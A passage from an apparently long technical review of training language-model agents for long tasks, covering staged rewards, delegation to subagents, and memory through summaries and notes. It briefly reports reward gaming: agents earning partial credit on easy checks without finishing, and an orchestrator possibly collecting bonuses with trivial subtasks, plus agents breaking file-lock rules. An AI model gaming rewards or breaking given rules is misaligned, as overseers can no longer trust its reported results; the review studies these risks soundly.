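| GRPO, complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| GRPO, staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

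Every version of GRPO far outperformed fine-tuning, and the 7B model far outperformed much larger general models such as Kimi K2.5, which scored below 15%. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need a staged reward and larger ones do better with partial credit throughout. The evidence for that is weaker, because the best and second-best rewards differ by less than two points at each size, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test requests. *Planner-R1* (2025), which also used TravelPlanner, found no measurable benefit from a curriculum alone, though more detailed rewards helped.

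Part of the improvement was in basic factual accuracy and consistency. The share of the 7B model's itineraries that passed all the common-sense checks rose from 33.1% after fine-tuning to 87.4% with partial credit, and the share that met all the traveller's requirements rose from 31.3% to 66.5%. The second increase is better evidence of planning, since an expensive flight on the first day leaves less money for the rest of the trip. Still, the example trajectories averaged only about nine tool calls, and the tools only look up information, so a poor early search can't spoil the task the way a bad edit can.

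Random tool failures during training hurt performance. After fine-tuning, the 7B model averaged 41.9% on question-answering benchmarks. Training it further with the reward that produced the best trip planner lowered that average to 36.7%, while using the reward for whole categories instead raised it to 42.9%. A training set of about 1,000 requests with a balanced mix of difficulty gave the best compromise between planning trips and answering questions.

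### Longer jobs in a terminal

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Tencent and several universities trained on 15,000 synthetic tasks in a command-line terminal, where actions have lasting effects. An attempt can run to more than 300 tool calls. In one kind of task, the agent must search hundreds of past code changes for the one that introduced a bug, fix the bug and prove that the fix works.

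The 122-billion-parameter starting model solved 43.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.0%, a gain of about 13 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are much longer, the trained agent scored 27.9%, about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of GPT-5.4. That shows the skills remain useful on longer tasks, but comparing the agent with other models doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. On Terminal-Bench Hard, the agent scored 38.0%, well above both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

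Yang and colleagues' first T1 run rewarded only complete success and never beat the fine-tuned model. Their second run rewarded the number of checks an attempt passed and used a critic to spread the credit across its steps. On TravelPlanner, by contrast, rewarding only complete success worked almost as well as partial credit. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had the model make eight attempts at each request, so one success could stand out from seven failures. T1 made only one attempt per task during training because attempts were expensive to run, and a pass or fail on a single attempt provides very little information. The two T1 runs may also have differed in other ways, because one of the team's task collections had graders that reported only pass or fail.

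Partial credit is risky because an agent could earn points for easy checks without finishing the task. The team filtered out tasks with weak graders and watched for attempts that grew suspiciously long.

### Making tasks longer in stages

If an agent nearly always fails long tasks, a lab can start with shorter ones, for example by limiting the number of turns and raising the limit as the agent improves. *AgentGym-RL* tested this with agents that answer questions by searching. With a limit of ten turns from the start, training often collapsed and the agents repeated pointless actions. With a limit of five, training was stable, but the agents stopped improving earlier. Agents whose limit started low and rose in stages eventually earned higher rewards than those with either fixed limit.

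*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to research agents that search the web and examine images, raising the limit in stages to 75 tool turns. In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, test scores were at first about the same as with a limit of 25, then declined. A weak agent that has gone off course uses the extra turns to go further off course, and each turn costs money. The full training method also includes distillation and a way to restart training when the agent's behaviour becomes too repetitive, so the results can't be attributed to the staged limit alone.

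In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) shorten the task by having the agent first practise only the last few steps of a successful trajectory. A turn limit, by contrast, shortens the attempt but leaves the task as hard as before. Once the agent succeeds reliably, they move the starting point back. If the task is to put a clean sponge on a cart, the agent might start with the clean sponge in its hand, then at the sink with a dirty one, and finally at the task's original starting point. At each stage, it is only a few actions away from a situation where it already knows how to finish the task.

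Their method also gives credit at two stages. The agent tries several short openings from the current starting point, then tries several times to complete the task from where each opening ended. An opening earns credit if the agent succeeds more often after it than after the others. If the agent succeeds three times in four after one opening, and half the time on average across all of them, that opening gets an advantage of +0.25. Each attempt to complete the task earns credit based on how it compares with other attempts from the same point. Crediting openings this way rewards actions for the opportunities they create later, which is close to rewarding planning directly.

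In a final phase, the agent starts each task from the beginning and explores situations that the example trajectories never reached. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. CRPS, an earlier method that also moves the starting point backwards, scored 83.0% and 61.0%, so the curriculum alone probably explains only a small part of the WebShop gain. Du and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from other papers and tested their method with a single trained model at each size. Their method also requires a successful trajectory for each training task and a way to restart from the middle of it, which may be impractical for large software projects.

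### How much of a long example to imitate

Men and colleagues' results might suggest that agents should learn from the longest examples available. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same terminal trajectories, cut off at different lengths. The fine-tuned models attempted each task in the original Terminal-Bench eight times.

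| Tokens kept per example | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 | 5 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 | 6 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 | 4 |

Agents trained on very short examples gave up too soon, presumably because agents tend to recover from mistakes late in a trajectory. Extending the examples from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens took about 15 more hours of training and brought no overall gain. Successful attempts also grew from 10.8 rounds to 12.7, which Dang and colleagues call over-persistence. They suggest that the later parts of trajectories vary so much that a model needs more examples to learn from them. The differences between the two longest settings are small and are based on one trained model each, so they are better evidence of diminishing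 returns than of harm.

Choosing among the long examples worked better than using them all. The researchers first trained the model on the opening parts of every trajectory, then trained it further on the continuations to which it assigned the highest probability. With examples of up to 16,000 tokens, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. Using only half of the long-example data still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%.

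## Splitting a task into subgoals and delegating them

Trainers can shorten a task by limiting an agent's turns or starting it near the goal. An agent can also shorten a task itself by splitting it into subgoals, which it handles one at a time or delegates to other agents. How much splitting a task helps depends on the subgoals.

Suppose the calendar program has dozens of leap-year bugs, spread across its reminders, repeating events and export feature. "Make the export tests pass for every date in February 2028" is a better subgoal than "Make the date handling more robust" because an agent can check whether it is finished. A subgoal also has to be reachable with the skills, tools and information of the agent that gets it, and reaching it has to help the whole task. An agent could rewrite the export feature flawlessly when the fault is in a date function that the whole program uses.

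Usefulness is usually the hardest of these to check early, except in formal mathematics. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, an agent can split a theorem into smaller statements and have the computer confirm that the theorem follows from them before anyone has proved them. In most other work, an agent finds out whether the parts complete the task only when it puts them together.

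### Options

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem long before language models. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised the option, a reusable course of action with three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Go to the door" could be an option for a robot. A high-level policy chooses the option and a low-level policy carries it out, so the high level makes a few decisions where a single policy would make hundreds. Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains policies at both levels, which is difficult because each level has to adapt as the other changes.

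### Agent Swarm

Moonshot avoids that trouble in Agent Swarm by training only the orchestrator, the high-level agent that uses tools to create subagents and assign them tasks. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the subagents run on earlier versions of the model, whose weights stay fixed during training. The orchestrator receives their replies much as it receives tool output. Training all the agents on the final result would make credit assignment even harder than it is for one agent, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. To save computation, Moonshot begins with small subagents and moves to larger ones later.

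The orchestrator's reward adds the two temporary bonuses to a score for the overall result, r<sub>perf</sub>:

r = λ<sub>1</sub> r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>

The bonus for creating subagents, r<sub>parallel</sub>, guards against what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step at a time. This happens easily because an orchestrator that delegates badly at first may score lower than one that does the work itself, and then it never gets practice at delegating.

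But a bonus for creating subagents can lead the orchestrator to create ones it doesn't need, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for completed subtasks, r<sub>finish</sub>, counters this. An orchestrator could presumably still collect that bonus by assigning trivial subtasks, which is one good reason to phase out both bonuses by shrinking λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>.

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can run, and it counts the length in critical steps:

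CriticalSteps = Σ<sub>t</sub> (S<sub>main</sub>(t) + max<sub>i</sub> S<sub>sub,i</sub>(t))

At each stage t, S<sub>main</sub> is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, usually one, and S<sub>sub,i</sub> is the number taken by subagent i. Only the slowest subagent's steps count as critical steps. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to assign three searches, which take 10, 12 and 20 steps, and one more to combine the results. That is 44 steps of work but only 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. If it had divided the searching evenly, into three jobs of 14 steps, there would have been 16 critical steps.

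The measure therefore favours balanced splits, but it doesn't penalise wasted computing. A fourth subagent that took 15 useless steps would leave the count at 22, because critical steps measure only how long the user waits.

The training tasks also encourage parallel work. They include searches across many independent sources, large batches of downloads, and analysis of long documents. A single agent would struggle to finish most of these tasks within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

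| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many items from many sources) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Moonshot designed the in-house tasks to suit a swarm, so a large gain on them is expected. The gain on BrowseComp may instead come from how the swarm manages context. Each subagent has its own context and returns only relevant results, which leaves more room in the orchestrator's context. A single K2.5 agent that discards its accumulated history when its context fills up scores 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points compared with the swarm's 17.8.

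The speed figures are better evidence that the orchestrator splits work sensibly. On WideSearch, the swarm took between a third and a little under a quarter of the single agent's time to reach the same score. As the target score rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline. Extra context space alone wouldn't have that effect. But all of these comparisons are between a swarm and a single agent, so they measure the set-up and the training together. An untrained orchestrator with the same tools might achieve part of the gain.

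Moonshot has since raised the swarm's limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps to 300 and 4,000 (*Kimi K2.6*, 2026). The company has not disclosed how it changed the training.

### Training only the planner

An orchestrator decides how many subagents to create and what each should do. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the trained model much less freedom. Its system, AgentFlow, answers questions in a fixed cycle. A planner sets the next subgoal and picks a tool, an executor runs the tool, and a verifier decides whether the system has enough information to stop. Once the verifier ends the cycle, a generator writes the answer. All four modules are copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and training changes only the planner.

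The researchers run the whole system eight times on each question. Another language model marks each final answer right or wrong, and GRPO gives all the planner's decisions within an attempt the same advantage. So the planner learns from the states its own choices lead to, including failed tool calls. *NEWTON* (2026) uses the same method to train a planner that directs video generation.

Because the other modules stay the same, the researchers could swap planners and compare the results over six benchmarks:

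| Planner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% |
| 7B model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's trajectories | 19.5% |
| 7B model trained with rewards | 55.7% |

GPT-4o is an old model now, but it was far larger than the trained planner that beat it by 11 points. Some of that planner's advantage probably comes from having learned what the other modules can do with a request. It is less clear why the fine-tuned planner scored only half as high as the original model. Li and colleagues blame imitation, which doesn't train a planner to adapt to tool results or recover from mistakes. But the original model had no such training either, so the fine-tuning may have damaged something more basic.

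It is also unclear how much of the improvement from rewards came from better subgoals. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the system's choice of tools changed, with Google searches falling from 66.2% to 10.9% of tool calls and Wikipedia searches rising from none to 59.8%. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 40.0%, but the system averaged only 1.9 turns, even when allowed ten. With so few subgoals per problem, better decomposition probably explains little of that rise.

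### Training both levels in turn

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the classical idea by training both levels, using one model as planner and executor. The model first reads the task and writes a list of subgoals in plain language. It then works through the list, writing a special token to mark each subgoal as done, which is in effect an option's stopping rule.

Each round of training has two phases:

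1. The planner writes several plans for one task, and the executor carries out each of them once, always choosing its most probable output. GRPO compares the results and updates only the words of the plans.
2. The executor makes several attempts at the plan that scored highest. GRPO compares those attempts and updates only the actions.

In the planning phase, the same executor carries out every plan, so a plan gets a positive advantage only if it leads to better results than the other plans. This is about as close as any of these methods comes to rewarding decomposition itself. It doesn't fully separate planning from execution, because both roles share one set of weights and an update to the plans can also change how the model acts. How well a plan does also depends on the current executor, so simple plans tend to score best early in training, when the executor is weak.

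Jin and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributes, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Executor trains on a random plan, not the best one | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| Fixed number of steps per subgoal | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| Both levels updated at once | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| No hierarchy (ordinary GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |

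The last row looks like the strongest evidence for splitting tasks, but it matches the published GRPO scores to the decimal, so it may not come from a new run with the same settings. On ALFWorld, at least, a well-tuned run without hierarchy can score much higher. The drop when both levels train at once is more convincing, and it supports the old concern that each level has trouble learning while the other keeps changing.

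Jin and colleagues also say their method learns from fewer samples. It reached 75% on ALFWorld after about 110 rounds, compared with 115 for GiGPO and 150 for GRPO. But each of its rounds includes two sets of attempts, so it may have no advantage in total attempts.

The planner writes its whole list before the executor acts. That works in a small household, where the model can learn that candles are usually on the countertop. In a large software project, the agent would need to revise its plan as it learned how the code worked. An orchestrator that creates subagents during the task can do this.

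### Teams of Claude agents

Anthropic has run much larger teams. Its accounts focus on harnesses, tools and prompts, so they show what a team can do but not which rewards, if any, taught the model to lead one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux kernel.

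In Anthropic's work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, agents split the statements to be proved into smaller ones. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller ones it was split into and shows which are ready to prove. Prove2Me also keeps a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse earlier results, Anthropic explained in September 2026. With a researcher's guidance, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days.

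*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without the platform or the researcher. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens. They had ordinary programming tools and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

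The team still got a good deal of help. Anthropic supplied the theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. The prompt defined the agents' roles and included instructions for the lead to split the problem and assign the parts. People had therefore made the top-level split, and every milestone came with a perfect grader. The agents had to divide up the work within and between milestones and keep 1,000 workers from duplicating it. This was a considerable feat of delegation, which an earlier model had not managed without Prove2Me. The newer model, the larger team and the supplied lemmas could all have contributed to the success.

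Current models seem to delegate best when delegation resembles a tool call. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Having one lead agent delegate to helpers avoids much of that problem.

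### Do rewards teach decomposition?

Moonshot gave Agent Swarm the tools for creating subagents, AgentFlow fixed the cycle of four modules, and HiMAC required a list of subgoals. Because the designers supplied this structure, none of these experiments could show a model inventing delegation. Serial collapse suggests that a model wouldn't readily do so, since Moonshot's orchestrator needed a reward bonus to use the tools it already had.

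Rewards teach a model to use the structure it is given well. AgentFlow's planner learned which tools to call, and Moonshot's orchestrator learned when parallel work helps. The orchestrator still had a reason to work in parallel as the bonuses shrank, because the limit on critical steps remained.

The main evidence that rewards also teach models to split tasks better is the swarm's speed and HiMAC's planning phase. In one of HiMAC's household tasks, putting a candle in the toilet, an early plan had the agent search a closed cabinet. A later plan sent the agent straight to the countertop and ended with a step to confirm the result. Most of that improvement is knowledge of where things are, although the extra check also improves the list of subgoals. Overall, there is stronger evidence that rewards teach models when and how to use a structure than that they teach a general skill of breaking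 problems down.

### Scoring the split separately

A success rate can be broken into two factors if the task requires every part:

P(success) = P(all parts done) × P(whole works | all parts done)

Say an orchestrator splits 100 jobs on the calendar program. The subagents complete every part in 60 of them, and the program works in 45 of those 60, so the second factor is 45/60, or 75%. In the other 15, the program failed even though every part passed its check. This suggests a bad split, such as a missing subtask or two parts that don't fit together, or a mistake in combining the parts.

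The first factor may be 60% because the parts were too hard or because the subagents were too weak. An evaluator can find out which by giving the same parts to a stronger agent. If that agent completes all of them in 95 of the 100 jobs, the parts were reasonable. An orchestrator should still be judged partly on its results with the subagents it has, since delegating well includes knowing what they can handle.

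AgentFlow tests the same thing by keeping the executor and swapping the planner instead. But the planner also chooses the tools, so the swap doesn't measure decomposition alone. A cleaner test would have each planner write only the subgoals, then pair every planner with several executors. A planner that does well with all of them is probably good at splitting tasks, while one that does well only with the executor it trained alongside may have adapted to that executor.

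## Memory across long tasks

Delegating work leaves more room in the orchestrator's context, but the orchestrator still has to keep track of what it has learned. Suppose the calendar agent discovers at turn 90 that the obvious leap-year fix breaks repeating events, then finds the same leap-year bug in the export feature at turn 250. Unless it still has a record of the discovery, it may try the same fix again.

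Chen and colleagues name three places to keep information: the context, a store outside it such as a notes file, and the model's weights. The context can hold the exact text of a failed test until space runs out. A note remains available after that, but it helps only if the agent wrote it and later looks it up. The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as the rule for leap years. Agents of this kind don't update their weights during a task, so a discovery at turn 90 has to go into the context or the notes.

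### Why a longer context isn't enough

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger of its two models scored above 0.82 on a test of finding particular items in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, but 0.59 at a million tokens, the model's full context.

That test specifies what the model should look for. During a real task, an agent also has to notice when an old fact becomes relevant. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to notice "behavioral state decay". An agent may read a requirement early on and violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry almost the same command that failed before, even though the record is still in its context. A longer context doesn't fix this, and it takes more compute because the model processes each new token against everything before it.

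Many harnesses therefore use compaction. When the context is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to summarize it, then restarts the model with the task instructions, the summary and the last turn or two. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the agent can find it again in the files.

The quality of the summary affects how well an agent performs. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that wrote summaries for their agent, GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent solved 50.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries from a second model and 55.5% with summaries from a third.

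### Rewarding a summary for later success

Self-Credit uses an agent's summaries to assign credit to earlier turns. CompactionRL instead trains the summaries themselves. For a 300-turn attempt at the calendar bug, it works like this:

1. At turn 100 the model writes a summary, and it continues from that summary and its last two turns.
2. At turn 200 it summarises again, including what it kept from the first summary.
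3. At turn 300 the tests pass, and the attempt earns a reward of 1.
4. All three stretches of work and both summaries share that reward. If the result is better than expected, the update makes the words of the summaries more likely, as well as the commands.

The signal is noisy because 200 turns of other decisions come between the first summary and the result. A critic helps by predicting success from the context at each point, so a summary written when success already looked likely earns less credit. Training handles each segment separately, which would make the first summary look as if success came right after it, so Li and colleagues also shrink the credit of earlier segments. They multiply each earlier segment's advantage by (γλ)<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments and γλ is a number just below 1. If γλ is 0.99999 and N is 50,000, the factor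 is about 0.61.

The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. All four versions used compaction in the test.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no training on summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction and training on summaries | 66.4% | 26.2% |

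Training on the summaries added 1.9 points on one benchmark and 4.5 on the other. The 4.5-point gain is only about four tasks, but GLM-4.7-Flash also improved on that benchmark, from 12.4% to 20.2%. Summaries grew longer and more detailed when the reward applied to them and shorter when it didn't.

A GRPO version, which gave every segment of an attempt the same advantage, scored only 61.8% and 21.3%. But much of CompactionRL's lead depends on how it weights tokens. When Li and colleagues averaged over segments instead of giving each token equal weight, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 60.0%, about where the model started.

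They also trained the model with a context of 160,000 tokens and no compaction. It scored 64.0% and 22.1%, lower than the compacting agent's scores, even though that agent's context held only 80,000 tokens. But the compacting agent could use as many as 320,000 tokens in total by compacting up to three times, so the comparison doesn't show that a summary is better than the full record.

Wu and colleagues describe another method, Context-Folding, in which the agent branches off to do a subtask, then replaces the finished branch with a short summary. Training rewards both how the agent splits the task and how it manages its context.

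### Comparing behaviour with and without the summary

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, give summaries a more immediate reward. A good summary, they argue, should leave the agent acting as it would have with the full history. After each compaction, the agent continues from the summary. The same model then scores every token of that continuation a second time, with the full history in view. The advantage of an action token a is:

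A = log π(a | full history) − log π(a | summary)

RECAP uses on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. If the summary at turn 100 omits the failed leap-year fix, the model might give the first token of that fix a probability of 0.4 with the summary, but only 0.02 with the full history. The token's advantage is then log(0.02/0.4), or about −3.0, so training makes the model less likely to repeat the fix. The summary's reward is minus the total difference between the two sets of probabilities up to the next compaction, so the omission lowers that reward too. RECAP adds both signals to the GRPO advantage and needs no extra attempts.

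Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model:

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000, with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| GRPO | 32,000, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32,000, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 128,000, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

Task reward alone helped a lot with search but barely helped with software, where attempts are much longer. RECAP leads by about seven of 150 questions on BrowseComp-Plus, and the averages are over repeated tests rather than repeated training runs. The result on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is more reliable.

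The reward for summaries by itself lowered the search score to 56.7% and made the summaries over 50% longer. Training only the actions that follow a summary raised the search score to 60.3%, and combining the two worked best on both benchmarks. RECAP may therefore partly teach agents how to work from a summary rather than how to write one.

RECAP also treats the full history as the ideal, which it may not be. Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors makes some models err more. A summary that omitted those errors could improve the agent's behaviour, but RECAP would discourage that change unless the task reward outweighed the penalty.

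### When attempts hold different memories

Notes stored outside the context cause a further problem for GRPO, which compares attempts as if they had faced the same situation. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an assistant that takes notes over many conversations with a user. One role picks out facts, and another adds, updates or deletes notes. The reward measures how well a separate model answers questions from the notes, with a penalty if the notes grow too long.

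Suppose that in the second conversation, one attempt deletes the name of the city where the user's sister lives from its notes, and another keeps it. In the ninth, the user mentions moving to "my sister's city", and both attempts record this correctly. Only the notes that still include the city's name show where the user lives now. GRPO would then penalize the attempt that deleted the name for its work in the ninth conversation, even though it made the mistake in the second.

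Memory-R2 keeps the overall comparison but adds a fairer one. It saves the notes before a conversation, reruns that conversation several times from the same copy, and compares those reruns only with each other. Restarting from a saved state is difficult in many environments, but it is easier here because the state is just a set of notes.

In tests with a fixed answering model, this raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, from 46.6 to 49.7. Training in stages of 8, 16 and 32 conversations had a much larger effect. When Yan and colleagues started with 32, the score fell to 24.1, presumably because early mistakes spoiled the later notes.

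With all parts built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Memory-R2 scored 50.6, compared with 40.7 for MemAgent and 26.6 for MEM1, two earlier trained memory methods. Training required only two long sets of conversations, but also questions with known answers and a record of which conversation contained the evidence for each, which a software project wouldn't normally supply.

### What labs disclose about compaction

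OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduces the company's first coding model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. The model compacts its session into a summary whenever it nears its context limit, and OpenAI has seen it work for more than 24 hours on one task. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether or how it rewarded the summaries. It ran all its published benchmarks with compaction on, so the scores don't show how much this training helped.

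Developers of open-weight models have since given more detail. Li and colleagues report that Zhipu used CompactionRL to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, but they give no separate results for the method at that size. Some of them worked on CompactionRL as interns at Zhipu.

In Moonshot AI's tests, Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp with compaction at 300,000 tokens and 90.4% with a full context of a million tokens and no compaction. K3's summaries seem to lose little that matters, at least on this benchmark.

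### A second agent that gives reminders

In all these methods, the working agent must notice when a remembered fact is relevant. Wu and colleagues, at Meta, gave that job to a separate memory agent, which runs beside an unmodified working agent. At every step, the memory agent reads the last eight messages and updates a store of facts and past attempts. It then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next prompt or adds nothing. In one simulated airline case, a customer claimed Gold status that the records didn't support. The working agent paid compensation when it ran without the memory agent, while the version with memory got a reminder to rely on the records.

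The first experiments involved no training. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. Opus is the stronger model, so Sonnet may have benefited from Opus's advice as well as its memory. When Opus also performed the tasks, the gains shrank to 2.4 and 2.5 points.

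Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system on τ²-Bench, again with Sonnet as the working agent:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% |
| Full memory agent | 61.2% |
| Whole store in every prompt, no reminders | 58.6% |
| Reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders without a store | 60.8% |

Reminders without any stored memory did almost as well as the full system, which suggests that much of the gain came from a second model monitoring recent events. Stored memory made the improvement more consistent. The full system improved Sonnet's results in all three kinds of customer service, while reminders without stored memory lowered its success on airline tasks to 62%, from 68% on its own.

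Next, the researchers trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as a memory agent for a larger Qwen model, whose weights stayed fixed. They first fine-tuned it to imitate the prompted memory agent. They then used GRPO to reward it for the larger model's results on terminal tasks, concentrating on turns that earlier attempts suggested were decisive.

| Memory agent | Average reward | Tasks solved |
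|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 56 |
| Untrained | 0.693 | 54 |
| After imitation | 0.720 | 58 |
| After GRPO | 0.734 | 58 |

Adding an untrained memory agent made results slightly worse, so reminders don't always help. Training the memory agent by imitation raised results above those without one. GRPO then raised the average reward further, but the working agent solved no additional tasks. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that rewards taught the memory agent to time its reminders better.

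Wu and colleagues tested transfer by using the trained memory agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they had kept out of training. Success rose from 37.6% with no memory agent to 41.1% with the trained one, or about three more tasks out of 85. This was the only comparison in the test, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from imitation, from GRPO or from neither.

### Keeping earlier reasoning

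Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and those thoughts can also serve as notes. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to keep all of them in its context during coding tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept its reasoning between tool calls but dropped it whenever the user sent a new message, so it then had to reconstruct its progress on the task. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the newer models keep their reasoning across user messages if the conversation involves tools, but still drop it in ordinary chat.

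K3's output can become unstable when a harness drops its earlier reasoning, possibly because Moonshot always kept that reasoning in context during training. Moonshot warns of the same problem when a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model, but gives no figures. K3 did well on BrowseComp with compaction, which also removes old reasoning, so a good summary may be an adequate substitute for it.

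*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping the model's earlier reasoning, especially in search and software engineering. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a benefit of about 2 to 5% on a test of tool use over several turns. MiniMax designed its model to carry its reasoning forward, so part of its gain may come from relying on a familiar format.

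Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured separately how much old and fresh reasoning help an agent. Their agents moved files and were not allowed to touch locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With fresh reasoning at each step, about 2% did, whether or not the agent could see its earlier reasoning. But when tasks ran for 16 turns instead of eight, keeping the earlier reasoning cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%.

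Outdated notes can also cause errors. In 75 cases, a file was locked after a note had correctly recorded it as unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times with its notes in view and 10 times without them. With fresh reasoning and the notes still in view, it made 21 errors. The models were small and the tasks short, but a coding agent faces the same risk when it edits a file and makes its notes about that file outdated.

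Keeping old reasoning may not help in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested this in four kinds of dialogue, and the average score fell in three of them. That fits DeepSeek's decision to drop old reasoning in ordinary chat.

### Testing memory apart from task success

Task success alone doesn't show how well an agent remembers, because an agent can fail with perfect notes or succeed without needing them. One way to isolate memory is to design a task that requires little else. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) uses a maze with a long corridor. The agent sees a clue at the start and must use it to turn the correct way at the far end. Any wrong step along the corridor brings an immediate penalty, so credit assignment is easy, and lengthening the corridor makes only the memory demand harder. In a second version, the agent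 must first go and look at the clue, an action that is rewarded only at the end. An agent that passes the first version but fails the second can remember the clue but hasn't learned to go and look at it.

For realistic tasks, evaluators can inspect the memory directly. Yan and colleagues measure how much of the evidence needed for their questions is missing from the notes. The share was 6.7% for Memory-R2 and 10.2% with ordinary GRPO. Less missing evidence doesn't always mean better answers. A version with separate weights for its two roles lost 33% of the evidence and its answers scored 44.3, while one that merged the roles lost only 18% but scored 39.1. So the usability of the notes also matters.

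Li and colleagues changed only the summariser, which tests whether a summary is useful to the agent that receives it. But they also instructed the summariser to include plausible next steps, so a stronger one may be supplying a plan as well as a memory. A stricter test would limit the summary to facts and past attempts, then give it to several different agents. Evaluators could also change one fact after the summary is written, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with the locks, to see whether the agent checks its notes against what has happened since.

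## Causal models of what actions will do

An agent's notes record what has already happened. To choose its next command, the agent also has to predict what that command will change, which is different from predicting what usually comes next.

### Seeing and doing

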